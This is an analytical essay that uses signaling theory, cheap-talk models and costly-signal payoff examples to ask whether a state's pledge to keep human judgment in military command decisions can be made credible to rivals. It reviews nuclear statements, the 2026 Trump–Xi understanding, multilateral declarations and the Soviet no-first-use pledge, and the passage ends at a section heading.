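# Costly signals and tied hands: can a pledge to keep human judgment in military command be made credible?

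## What the pledge promises and why rivals doubt it

A pledge of human judgment is a state's promise that human commanders will make certain military decisions themselves rather than merely approve an AI system's choices. Some governments have made similar statements about nuclear weapons. Armed forces are adopting AI systems that sift intelligence, rank targets and compare courses of action. A state that let such systems make its command decisions might act faster or judge better than a rival that did not. Other states therefore have good reason both to want the promise and to doubt it.

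Economists, and later scholars of international relations, developed signaling theory to explain how someone with private information can convince an audience that knows he has a motive to lie. His message must carry a cost that a liar would be unwilling to bear. In game theory, a commitment is credible when the other side believes it because keeping it will be in the promiser's own interest when the time comes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies that standard to a similar pledge, a promise by the United States not to threaten other nations' survival even if powerful AI made doing so easy.

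### Which decisions, and how much deference

A pledge is only as definite as its list of decisions. Four belong on the list:

- nuclear launch, the order to use nuclear weapons;
- opening hostilities, the choice to use force against another state at all;
- campaign plans, which settle where, in what order and with what forces to fight;
- targeting, the choice of the people and objects to strike.

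The pledge burdens some decision-makers much more than others. A head of government may never face a launch decision, while a staff in a large war makes targeting decisions every day, under time pressure.

A pledge about opening hostilities needs careful wording. Erskine and Miller, introducing a set of articles on AI and the decision to go to war, describe two ways AI can enter that decision: automated self-defence, and decision-support systems that advise the people who choose. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, takes up the objection that no such system is likely to be the main reason a state starts a full-scale war. Its advice is more likely to inform limited force, such as a drone strike or a special forces raid. If that is right, a pledge that covered "war" but not limited strikes would omit the decisions that AI advice is most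 likely to influence.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, treats automation as the degree to which decision-making authority shifts from human operators to machines. This report distinguishes four levels. AI may inform a commander by collecting and summarizing what the commander needs to know. It may recommend a course of action, which the commander then weighs. Humans may approve its proposals as a matter of routine. Or AI may decide, with no human authorization in time to affect the outcome. Deference to AI means letting the system's judgment settle the decision, so the pledge permits AI that informs or recommends, but rules out both routine approval and open delegation.

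That makes the line hard to check, because a recommendation can look the same on paper whether an officer weighed it or simply approved it. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, describes a design in which an AI agent may rank targets by criteria that the command has set beforehand. Any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems must pass a human-approval gate and come with a justification that the officer can trace to the data and reject. An officer who reads the justification and sometimes says no keeps the pledge, but one who presses "approve" all through a shift breaks it, even though both use the same software and gate and leave much the same log. Officers may also face pressure to make approval routine. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the United States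 has used decision-support systems in its war against Iran to get information to commanders faster and so speed up targeting.

### Hidden type and hidden action

A rival that hears the pledge is ignorant of two things, and it helps to keep them apart.

A rival can't directly observe two things. The first is what the pledging state wants. A state is restrained if it gains nothing from secretly deferring to AI, and opportunist if it does gain. Only the state knows which it is, so game theorists call this a hidden type. The second is what the state's command staff do from day to day, which is called hidden action. Even if the rival knew the head of government's intentions, it would not know whether the night shift in an operations centre weighs the machine's advice or passes it on, and the head of government may not know either.

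The two doubts call for different remedies. Patell and Guest observe that if adversaries lack only information about a state's motives, conveying that information is enough, but if the state will have an incentive to go back on its word, it has to change its own future choices. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, likewise separates signaling from commitment and remarks that scholars had often confused the two. Proof of good intentions addresses doubts about a state's motives but does little to keep its staff from sliding into approving whatever appears on the screen.

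A state's type can also change. Most formal models fix it at the start, which Patell and Guest think is unrealistic because governments change, and so do the aims of the people in them. They add that an adversary may expect a state's preferences to become more aggressive as it nears dominance. The pledge on military command raises the same worry, because a cabinet can make it sincerely in peacetime and no longer want to keep it some weeks into a war it is losing.

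### Threats and promises of restraint

Most of the theory concerns a different sort of statement, typically a threat to fight. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make others believe them. They can tie their hands, so that they will suffer politically at home if they do not follow through, or they can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops. The challenger may suspect that the leader is bluffing, but if the leader breaks their word by backing down, the challenger can see it.

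The pledge is an assurance. According to *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, a threat helps convince an adversary that a state will fight if challenged, while an assurance helps convince it that the state will not attack if left unchallenged. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to found the study of coercion, saw that a threat needs an assurance, because a man has no reason to stop if you will shoot him either way. Later writers mostly studied threats. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, trace the neglect of assurances to the Cold War, when the prospect of mutual nuclear destruction made each superpower's restraint seem believable without further effort. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion, reports a similar imbalance in US policy, where National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain on average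 thirteen times more threats than coercive assurances.

Cebul and colleagues argue that power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less so. They tested this in a survey experiment in which US citizens reacted to an imaginary dispute with China. The responses supported both claims, and a reputation for restraint made China's assurances more credible. The respondents were members of the public, not defence ministers, so the result is suggestive at best. If defence ministers react the same way, the state with the best military AI will have the most difficulty convincing rivals that it will keep its pledge.

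In Fearon's models, tying hands raises the cost of backing down. Patell and Guest adapt them so that it raises the cost of exploiting an advantage instead. The pledge of human judgment needs a further change because a breach is harder to detect. Patell and Guest consider an assault on another country's sovereignty, which the victim could hardly overlook, whereas a breach of this pledge is a habit among staff officers or a software setting. A rival could be outmanoeuvred for months and attribute it to good generalship. Any penalty for breaking the pledge has to wait until somebody establishes that it was broken, a problem that hardly arises in the classic models of threats.

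Describing the tradition that Schelling began, Reiter lists giving computers the ability to start wars as one way states can tie their hands. This was meant to make a threat believable by removing the chance for a human to relent. A pledge of human judgment keeps that chance open, so a state may have reason to refuse it for the sake of deterrence, even if it has no plan to cheat.

### A running example

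A small game models the problem precisely. State A knows its own type and makes the pledge. State B hears the pledge and chooses whether to keep human command or turn to AI command. If B keeps human command ("holds back"), A then chooses whether to honour the pledge or secretly defer to AI.

| Outcome | Restrained A | Opportunist A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B turns to AI command | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| B holds back, A keeps human command | 0 | 0 | 0 |
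| B holds back, A secretly defers to AI | 0 | 10 | −12 |

The structure follows Patell and Guest's, with AI command replacing preventive war and secret deference replacing conquest. Here c is the 4 that A loses if B turns to AI, and G is the 10 that an opportunist gains by secret deference. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers are illustrative, and only their order and rough proportions matter.

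Let p be B's estimate of the chance that A will secretly defer if B holds back. Holding back then gives B an expected payoff of (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−12), or −12p. Turning to AI command gives −4 for certain. B therefore holds back only if −12p is at least −4, so p must be one third or less. If B thinks the chance is one half, it expects to lose 6 by holding back, and it turns to AI command. If A is in fact restrained, both states lose 4 needlessly.

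Patell and Guest derive the same rule for a state that may change type after it has signaled: the chance of a change must not exceed the rival's cost of acting early divided by its loss if exploited. The rule applies whatever the source of the doubt, so doubts add up. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A is an opportunist, and that every opportunist will cheat. Suppose B also thinks that, under a restrained government, there is a 20 percent chance that the staff will slide into routine approval anyway. Either doubt alone would leave B willing to hold back, but together they put the chance that the pledge fails at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36 percent, and B turns to AI command.

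Why does A's bare word not settle the matter? Look at what each type gains by being believed. A restrained A gets 0 where it would have got −4, an improvement of 4. An opportunist that is believed can cheat and get 10 where it would have got −4, an improvement of 14. The state that B most needs to screen out is the one keenest to make the pledge. (A restrained A gets 0 whether it defers or not. The example supposes that it keeps its word, as even a trivial penalty would make it do.)

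If B's starting estimate is already below one third, it will hold back without any pledge. This agrees with the model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, where assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. This threshold of one third depends on B's circumstances, and an enthusiast for military AI is much harder to reassure than a sceptic. If AI command lowered B's payoff by only 1, because B trusted its machines and feared no accidents, B would hold back only at a chance of one in twelve or less.

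A's temptation depends on what A's leaders believe they would gain, and B has to estimate that belief from outside. The actual gain, G, might be zero or negative. Renic argues that "success" means something different in each war, which makes past cases poor training data, and that will, morale and luck are hard to measure. A state that deferred to AI on whether to fight might therefore fight worse. But A's leaders could still expect a gain, since Renic also fears false confidence in such systems.

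### Four kinds of costly signal

If words are not enough, A can attach costs to them. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies these costs by whether the state incurs them now or later and whether they depend on its subsequent actions. Two of the four resulting combinations are Fearon's mechanisms, and Quek added the other two.

| | Cost falls whatever the state does later | Cost depends on what the state does later |
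|---|---|---|
| State pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| State pays later | Installment cost | Tied hands |

Real signals usually combine these kinds of cost. In Quek's example, the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country. Construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Bomb shelters are an example of a reducible cost. The state pays for them up front and recovers some of their value if it carries out its threat and goes to war, because fewer of its people die. For the pledge, A has to recover its outlay by keeping human command instead, much as a tenant recovers a deposit.

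CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the same four categories to AI. Its examples include public policy statements for tying hands, testing facilities for sunk costs, continuing verification of AI systems for installment costs, and investment in more interpretable models for reducible costs. CSET defines costly signals as those that leave the sender worse off if it breaks its word. Read strictly, that definition excludes sunk and installment costs, which a state bears whether or not it keeps its promise.

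A sunk or installment cost does not change A's later choice between honesty and deference, so it can help only if B learns something about A's type from it. Tied hands and reducible costs do change that choice, so they can restrain even an opportunist if the cost is large enough and a breach is discovered.

Quek also tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults. Each read that country X had threatened war over a piece of territory and had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to the threat, on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They then judged how likely X was to carry out the threat. With sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a cost of 10 made the threat more credible, but a cost of 2 did not. Reducible costs raised credibility at both levels. That is mildly encouraging for deposit-like schemes, but the respondents were judging a threat of war, were told the cost to X, and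 did not have to consider whether anyone would find out that X had broken its word.

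## Cheap talk: what a declaration alone can convey

A government can pledge to keep human judgment in military command by agreeing to a sentence in a communiqué. It gives up little by making the pledge, or by breaking it if nobody punishes the breach. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk.

### Why the bare pledge tells B nothing

Suppose that, in the running example, B thinks there is an even chance that A is an opportunist, and so plans to switch to AI command. A then announces that its commanders will make their own decisions. Should B change its mind?

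Suppose B believes any state that makes the pledge and distrusts any state that stays silent. Both types then make the pledge, because both gain by being believed. The pledge therefore leaves B's estimate at one half, and B has no reason to keep its policy. The result is a pooling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which both types behave alike and so reveal nothing. More solemn wording does not help, because an opportunist can use the same words just as easily.

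A declaration can still look effective if B already trusted A, even though B would have held back without it.

Refusing the pledge is more informative than making it. If a state loses nothing by making the pledge, it must have some reason to refuse. Suppose that one opportunist in ten refuses and every restrained state accepts. After a refusal, B is certain that the state is an opportunist. After an acceptance, B's estimate of that probability falls only from 50 percent to about 47, still far above the one third at which B would hold back. In practice a refusal is much weaker evidence, because a state may have innocent reasons for it. It may want its rivals to fear automatic retaliation, or it may distrust whoever drafted the text. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to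 talk* (2026), that Chinese officials "naturally view" American proposals to limit a capability as a trap.

### When costless words do inform

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can carry information if the speaker and listener want partly the same thing. In their best-known example, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, and the listener, who thinks every value equally likely, chooses an action to match it. The speaker prefers an action that differs from the number by a fixed amount, b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action chosen and the one that side prefers.

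To apply this to military AI, let the number be the share of A's command work that relies on AI advice. B wants its precautions to match that share, and A wants them to be 0.1 lower. A cannot credibly state the exact share, because it would understate it and B would expect that. But A can credibly say whether the share is above or below 0.7. B then assumes the middle of the range A names, and sets its precautions at 0.35 if A says "below" and 0.85 if A says "above". If A's true share is exactly 0.7, it wants precautions of 0.6, halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the two answers. If its share is lower, it does better by saying "below", and if its share is higher, by saying "above", so A tells the truth in both cases.

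The dividing line is at 0.5 + 2b, where b measures how far the two sides' interests diverge. As b grows, "below" covers more of the range, and once b reaches one quarter it covers all of it, so A's message conveys no information. The pledge is an even worse case, because A wants B to hold back whichever type A is.

Anne Sartori's *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) gives another reason why talk between rivals can work. A state caught bluffing loses credibility in later disputes, so it has a reason to stay honest when the temptation to lie is modest. The running example gives a rough idea of how likely exposure must be to keep A honest. Being believed is worth 4 per round to an A that keeps its word. If the situation recurs indefinitely and A values each round at nine tenths of the one before, its future credibility is worth 36. Cheating now gains 10. Let q be the chance that someone proves the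 breach, after which B never believes A again. A does at least as well by staying honest if 36q is at least 10, so q must be about 28 percent or more.

A government that expects to lose office, or expects the present war to settle everything, cares less about later rounds. If A values each round half as much as the one before, its future credibility is worth only 4, and even knowing it would be discovered would not deter it.

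Sartori's theory fits threats better than it fits this pledge. A bluff is exposed when the state backs down, but a breach of the pledge may stay hidden, so q could be close to zero.

### What a text can settle without proving intent

A declaration can still be useful to a state that does not believe it. It can define terms such as "major operation" or "human control", so that the parties do not quarrel by accident over a practice that one of them thought was allowed. An opportunist has some reason to prefer vague terms, because they leave it a defence if the facts come out. B may therefore learn a little more from a state's willingness to define terms precisely than from the pledge itself, though an opportunist that feels sure of its secrecy can also agree to precise terms.

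A declaration also gives people something to compare conduct with. If a leaked log showed that officers had approved every AI recommendation within seconds, that would be a questionable way to run a war even if their government had promised nothing, but after a clear pledge the log would also be evidence of a broken promise.

Talks can also open a channel for emergencies. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. These measures are not enforced or verified, and they do not limit what either side builds.

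Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The two sides' interests overlap here, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. If A's system did the damage by accident, both A and B want B to know that. The overlap shrinks in a military crisis, because a deliberate attacker would also want to call its attack a malfunction. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

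### The nuclear statements

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" makes the promise fairly broad, since it covers the warning and analysis that come before a launch order. The three governments did not define how much involvement they meant, and the promise did not cover conventional war.

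Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower text in November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks. This wording covers only the decision itself, so AI could still run the warning sensors, estimate whether an attack was under way and draw up the options. A president with a few minutes to decide and one recommended option on the screen would still count as being in control of the decision. The Los Angeles Times later described the two sides as having agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which would be a much larger concession.

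Even these few words were hard to agree on. When officials from the two countries met in Switzerland in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. *Η απειλή των πυρηνικών όπλων στα χρόνια της ΑΙ* (2025), an opinion article in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, says the negotiation took more than a year and that Russia has opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies. Governments evidently see some risk in making such statements. They may fear that one concession will lead to the next, or that somebody will hold them to the words, but a rival can infer little from either fear about how their nuclear staffs use AI.

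The leaders of the United States, China and Russia issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) lists its four points, which concern nuclear dangers, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials. None is a three-way version of the 2024 text, though the declaration would have been an obvious place for one. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

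Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on that sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and the five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it on 3 January 2022. Fifty-two days later, as Croucher (2026) recalls in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use. The hints did not strictly contradict the sentence, because only a nuclear war would. When a declaration rules out only a catastrophe, rivals have very little they can check.

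### The Trump–Xi understanding on military decisions

The closest thing to the pledge of human judgment is an understanding between Trump and Xi, reached during the same visit to Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Unlike the earlier US–Chinese text, this understanding covers conventional war.

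It still falls well short of the pledge. An officer who presses "approve" without reading is "involved", so the wording allows the routine approval that the pledge rules out. Bessent also spoke of "military decisions that SI makes" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI), which implies that the machine decides and the human takes part. "Launched" covers the start of an operation but perhaps not the thousands of targeting decisions that follow. Nobody has defined "major", so it might not cover the limited strikes that Renic thinks AI advice is most likely to influence.

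The understanding also appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says more generally that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. China could therefore deny that it ever accepted Bessent's version. If Chinese staff officers did let AI settle their decisions, the United States would have to establish what Xi had agreed to before turning to what the officers had done.

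In the same VOA report, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations if there are no clear limits on which decisions humans must make. He added that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments would need to agree on what "major" means and how much human participation is required. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

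The dialogue announced in September might be where they do so, although its stated agenda is broader. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Bessent said in November he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Human command of a technology differs from human command of an army, because a general staff could have full control of its AI system, including the ability to switch it off at any moment, and still follow its every recommendation.

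### Texts with many signatories

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is not legally binding, and its final version omits a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons that appeared in an early draft. It calls for military AI to operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control", for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses, and for training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The training provision comes closest to addressing routine approval, but a state could hold the courses, keep the chain of command and still have its officers approve everything.

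The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain have produced further non-binding texts. At the meeting in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present signed a set of principles that affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China declined, though the United States had endorsed the previous summit's text in 2024. That reversal is informative, but it has an explanation unrelated to any secret deference to machines. VOA reports that Trump has said his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

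Most governments at the United Nations want binding rules on a related problem, autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The General Assembly cannot make such rules binding, so the question of negotiations went to the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch complained in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that some states had used the convention's consensus rule to block progress.

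The conference ended in a compromise. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would cover only a small part of the pledge. Human Rights Watch defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. That definition excludes software that recommends a campaign plan, as well as software that proposes a target to an officer who then approves it, even with little thought.

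| Text | Least human role that would satisfy it | Who could tell if a state broke it |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and French statement, 2022 | Some human control and involvement in every critical step towards nuclear use | Insiders in that state's nuclear command |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | A human makes the final nuclear decision, perhaps on AI advice alone | The leader and a few aides |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | A human chain of command answers for the use of AI | Military staff and auditors, if they could agree on what counts as a breach |
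| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | A human approves the start of a major operation | Command staff, though the governments could dispute the terms |
| Instrument on autonomous weapons, still to be drafted | Undecided | Perhaps investigators with access to a captured weapon and its software |

None of the four existing texts gives other states a right to inspect or sets a penalty for a breach. A state that learned of a breach could protest, publish what it knew or abandon its own restraint, though abandoning restraint would hurt both sides. CSET counts even votes in multilateral bodies as tying hands, which is right if some audience at home or abroad would punish a breach.

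### The Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first

The Soviet pledge of 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first is a fairly close test of a declaration about hidden military plans. On 15 June the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, read the UN General Assembly a message from Leonid Brezhnev making the promise. NATO governments, which kept the option of first use in case of a conventional attack, gave it little weight. They could not see Soviet war plans, and a Soviet Union that intended to strike first would have had good reason to make the same promise.

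After German reunification, officials and historians read the records of the East German army. They found Warsaw Pact plans and exercises that involved early and extensive nuclear strikes, including some from the years after Brezhnev's pledge. Many commentators concluded that the pledge had been a sham.

The records do not quite prove that. In many exercises the Pact's forces struck in reply to a NATO nuclear attack, or to pre-empt one that seemed imminent. A pre-emptive strike would break the letter of the promise, though a Soviet planner might have seen it as defence. Armies also prepare for contingencies that their governments hope to avoid. In interviews for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (John Hines and colleagues, 1995), former Soviet officers described a General Staff that had increasingly hoped to win by conventional means. The leaders may have meant what they said while their staffs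 went on rehearsing something else. The pledge of human judgment faces the same gap between a government's intentions and its staff's habits.

In 1982, Western governments had no way to establish whether the Soviet Union meant its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The files that could settle the question were opened only after East Germany ceased to exist in 1990. Russia dropped the pledge in its 1993 military doctrine and did not have to answer to anyone for doing so.

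A pledge of human judgment would be harder to test than Brezhnev's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The whole world would have noticed a Soviet first strike, and historians could look for the written war plans. If a command staff spends a war approving whatever its software recommends, the records may show only that an officer approved each recommendation, without showing whether the officer exercised any judgment.

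## Sunk and installment costs: paying to show restraint

A state can spend money to try to convince a rival that it will keep its pledge. It might keep a large staff of human planners, send officers on long courses or build centres to test its military software. These sunk and installment costs don't change the state's later temptation to break the pledge, so they can help only if the rival infers something about the state from its willingness to pay.

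### Spence's condition

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when an expense supports that kind of inference, using education as his example. Suppose employers cannot observe ability, and pay 2 to workers they believe are able and 1 to everyone else. If they treat a certificate as evidence of ability, it raises a worker's wage by 1. The course teaches nothing useful, but it takes effort equivalent to 0.75 in wages for an able worker and 1.5 for a less able one. Only able workers will take it, so employers are right to trust the certificate. If the effort were equivalent to 0.75 for everyone, everyone would take the course and employers would learn nothing from the certificate.

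An expense distinguishes a sincere party from a deceptive one only if the deceptive party would find it more expensive or gain less from it. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* applies this idea to hiring, where generative AI has made it much easier for candidates to produce the material that employers use to judge them.

Threats of war can meet the condition. A state willing to fight for a province usually values it more than a bluffer does, so it gains more if its rival gives way and can justify spending more on mobilizing troops. But a dishonest state has more to gain from a pledge of restraint than an honest one does.

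### The opportunist can always pay more

In the running example, being believed is worth 4 to a restrained A and 14 to an opportunist. If B will hold back only when A pays, each type will spend at most what being believed is worth to it.

| Expense | Restrained A | Opportunist A | What B should infer from payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pays, and is 1 better off | Pays, and is 11 better off | Nothing, because both types pay |
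| 8 | Refuses | Pays, and is 6 better off | A is an opportunist |
| 15 | Refuses | Refuses | Neither type has a reason to pay |

Paying 8 would backfire, because B would realize that only an opportunist could want to pay so much and would turn to AI command. The opportunist would foresee this and not pay. Raising the price deters the restrained state long before it would deter the opportunist.

Even if payment only partly persuades B, an opportunist will pay more than a restrained A. Suppose that paying gives A an even chance that B will hold back. That chance is worth 2 to a restrained A and 7 to an opportunist. The ratio is the same at any level of persuasion, so the opportunist will pay up to three and a half times as much.

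An expense can also become compulsory without being informative. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A will cheat, which is low enough for B to hold back, but B treats a refusal to pay as an admission that A will cheat. An honest A and a cheating A will then both pay anything up to 4, so B's estimate will stay at 20 percent.

### What carries over from the case of decisive advantage

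Patell and Guest prove the same result for a more extreme case, in which AI is about to give the United States a decisive advantage and a rival is considering preventive war. They write V<sub>D</sub> for what an aggressive state would gain by exploiting the advantage and c for what it would lose in the war (corresponding to 10 and 4 in the running example). Suppose only a restrained state pays an amount m, so the rival doesn't attack a state that pays. If m is less than V<sub>D</sub> + c, an aggressive state does better by paying too. If m is more than V<sub>D</sub> + c, an aggressive state would rather face the war, but so would a restrained one, because peace is worth less to it. In both cases, the two types of state act alike, and the rival can't tell them apart by whether they pay.

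They then suppose that an aggressive state also suffers if it leaves its advantage unused, since its rival might catch up. This makes no difference to a sunk cost, because the aggressive state intends to use its advantage and so never suffers that loss.

The result also holds at lower stakes. An opportunist that gained only 1 from secret deference would still pay up to 5, while the restrained state would pay at most 4.

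The running example relies on a simplification that suits preventive war better than military command. In Patell and Guest's model, the war ends the game, and the aggressive state loses its chance to dominate. But if B turns to AI command, an opportunist can openly do the same. Suppose the opportunist expects to do fairly well in that contest and end up with 2 rather than −4. B's trust is then worth 8 to it, still twice what it is worth to a restrained state. Trust is worth more to the restrained state only if the opportunist expects to end up with more than 6, and a state that confident of winning an open contest has little reason to make the pledge.

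A more serious doubt is whether both types fear B's AI equally. A government that keeps humans in command because it thinks machine command is dangerous may also fear that a rival's AI will start a war by accident. If a restrained A expected to lose 16 when B adopted AI command, and an opportunist expected to lose only 4, an expense of 15 would separate them. For separation to work, the restrained state's expected loss must exceed the opportunist's by more than G, the gain from secret deference, which is possible when G is small. But B would have to be confident that restrained governments are that frightened, and the honest state in this example would have to spend 15 to avoid a loss of 16.

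### Spreading the payments out

Suppose A instead commits to paying 1 a year for three years. Ignoring any discount for delay, the total is again 3, and both types will pay it. An opportunist can match a restrained state's payments each year and still defer to AI whenever that suits it, so it never has less reason than the restrained state to keep paying. Patell and Guest therefore find that installment costs fail just as sunk costs do.

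A state may also stop paying its installments. Quek distinguishes costs that a state cannot escape, such as the upkeep of a structure that would cost more to dismantle than to maintain, from costs that it can abandon. He points out that a state may have to tie its hands to convince others that it will keep paying the second kind. A state can abandon a ten-year budget for training human planners, for example, if its legislature votes on spending each year.

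Regular payments have one modest use. If A stops paying after a change of government, B should be alarmed, because A's policy may have changed too. Continued payment shouldn't reassure B much, since an opportunist that wanted to keep its deference secret would take care to keep paying.

### Human staffs, training and exercises

So far, the expense has been the same for both types. Spence's condition might hold if A spent the money on something only a restrained state would use, most obviously human staff officers.

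Suppose a large planning staff costs 16. A state that relies on its officers' judgment gets 13 back through better decisions, so its net cost is 3. An opportunist, whose software makes the decisions, gets nothing back and bears the full 16. A restrained A will pay up to 4 and an opportunist up to 14, so only the restrained state keeps the staff, and B can safely hold back.

Now suppose the staff is worth as little as 3 to the opportunist. The opportunist's net cost falls to 13, so it keeps the staff, and B learns nothing. The signal works only if the staff's value to a restrained state exceeds its value to an opportunist by more than G.

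An opportunist has good reason to value its officers, because someone has to sign the orders. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a human can formally authorize the use of force after the system has already shaped the decision. That arrangement still requires staff, so a headquarters run this way may have as many officers as one where they argue over every plan.

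The opportunist also needs human staff in reserve, because an enemy may jam its communications, feed it false data or find a weakness in its model. The more a state relies on AI command, the more it will want people who can take over. It may also keep its staff simply because armies are slow to change. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists cultural inertia among eight bottlenecks to adoption. B should not treat a staff that survives through inertia as evidence of restraint.

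The restrained side faces a difficulty too. Patell and Guest observe that the signaling value of spending to make AI models follow their specifications depends on how much developers and governments would have spent anyway. The same is true of spending on officers. Every army employs planners for its own purposes, so B can draw conclusions only from those an opportunist would have dismissed. If A hires another thousand to signal restraint, even an honest army may find little for them to do.

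Training comes closer to Spence's example. Officers who weigh plans every day stay in practice at no extra cost, while those who have spent years approving AI recommendations probably lose the skill, and their state would have to pay to restore it. A demanding exercise with the AI switched off should therefore cost an opportunist more, much as the course cost the less able worker more. But a good performance would show only that the officers can decide for themselves, not whether they do so when the software is running. An opportunist could also keep one well-drilled headquarters for display, at a fraction of the cost of training the whole army.

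Appointments have a similar limit. Patell and Guest suggest that a government could promote people whose records show restraint, though they think this may be weak on its own because outsiders may not be able to tell how committed those people are. For this pledge, the government might promote a general known for overruling machine recommendations. A restrained government loses nothing by doing so, while an opportunist risks obstruction, so the appointment does burden the opportunist more, as a credible signal should. Yet no general can review every recommendation that a staff approves, and a government can replace an inconvenient commander once the war has begun.

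Arms reductions are better suited to signaling restraint. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Those divisions were more useful to a government planning an attack than to one planning only to defend itself, so giving them up was a greater sacrifice for the kind of government the West feared. By contrast, an opportunistic government that employs human planners gives up nothing it needs to defer to AI.

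The better reason to spend on officers is that training them might reduce the temptation to defer to AI in secret. If training improved the results of human command by 6 and did nothing for AI command, the opportunist's gain from secret deference would fall from 10 to 4. It would still cheat if it expected no penalty, but a smaller penalty would be enough to stop it.

### Testing centres and licences

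CSET takes a more favourable view of such spending. Besides testing facilities, it counts licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms as sunk costs, and tools for accounting for the chips in data centres as installment costs. It concedes that signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences, but still considers them necessary.

A testing centre is poor evidence for a pledge of human judgment, because a state that means to let software settle its decisions badly needs to know whether the software works. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that without benchmarks based on real military tasks, the promise of "agentic warfare" will prove brittle. Steckler also lists testing and evaluation requirements among the bottlenecks to adoption. A new testing centre could help clear that bottleneck. If it did, it would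 be worth more to an opportunist than to a restrained state, and Spence's condition requires the reverse.

CSET's view is more persuasive for a different promise, that A will not field unreliable systems. A reckless government would see little use in a testing centre, so paying for one might distinguish a careful government from a reckless one. B also has reason to care whether A is careful, since an accident could hurt both sides. Accounting for chips might also help B by letting it observe more about A's computing, regardless of what the accounting cost A.

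### Whether rivals credit the spending

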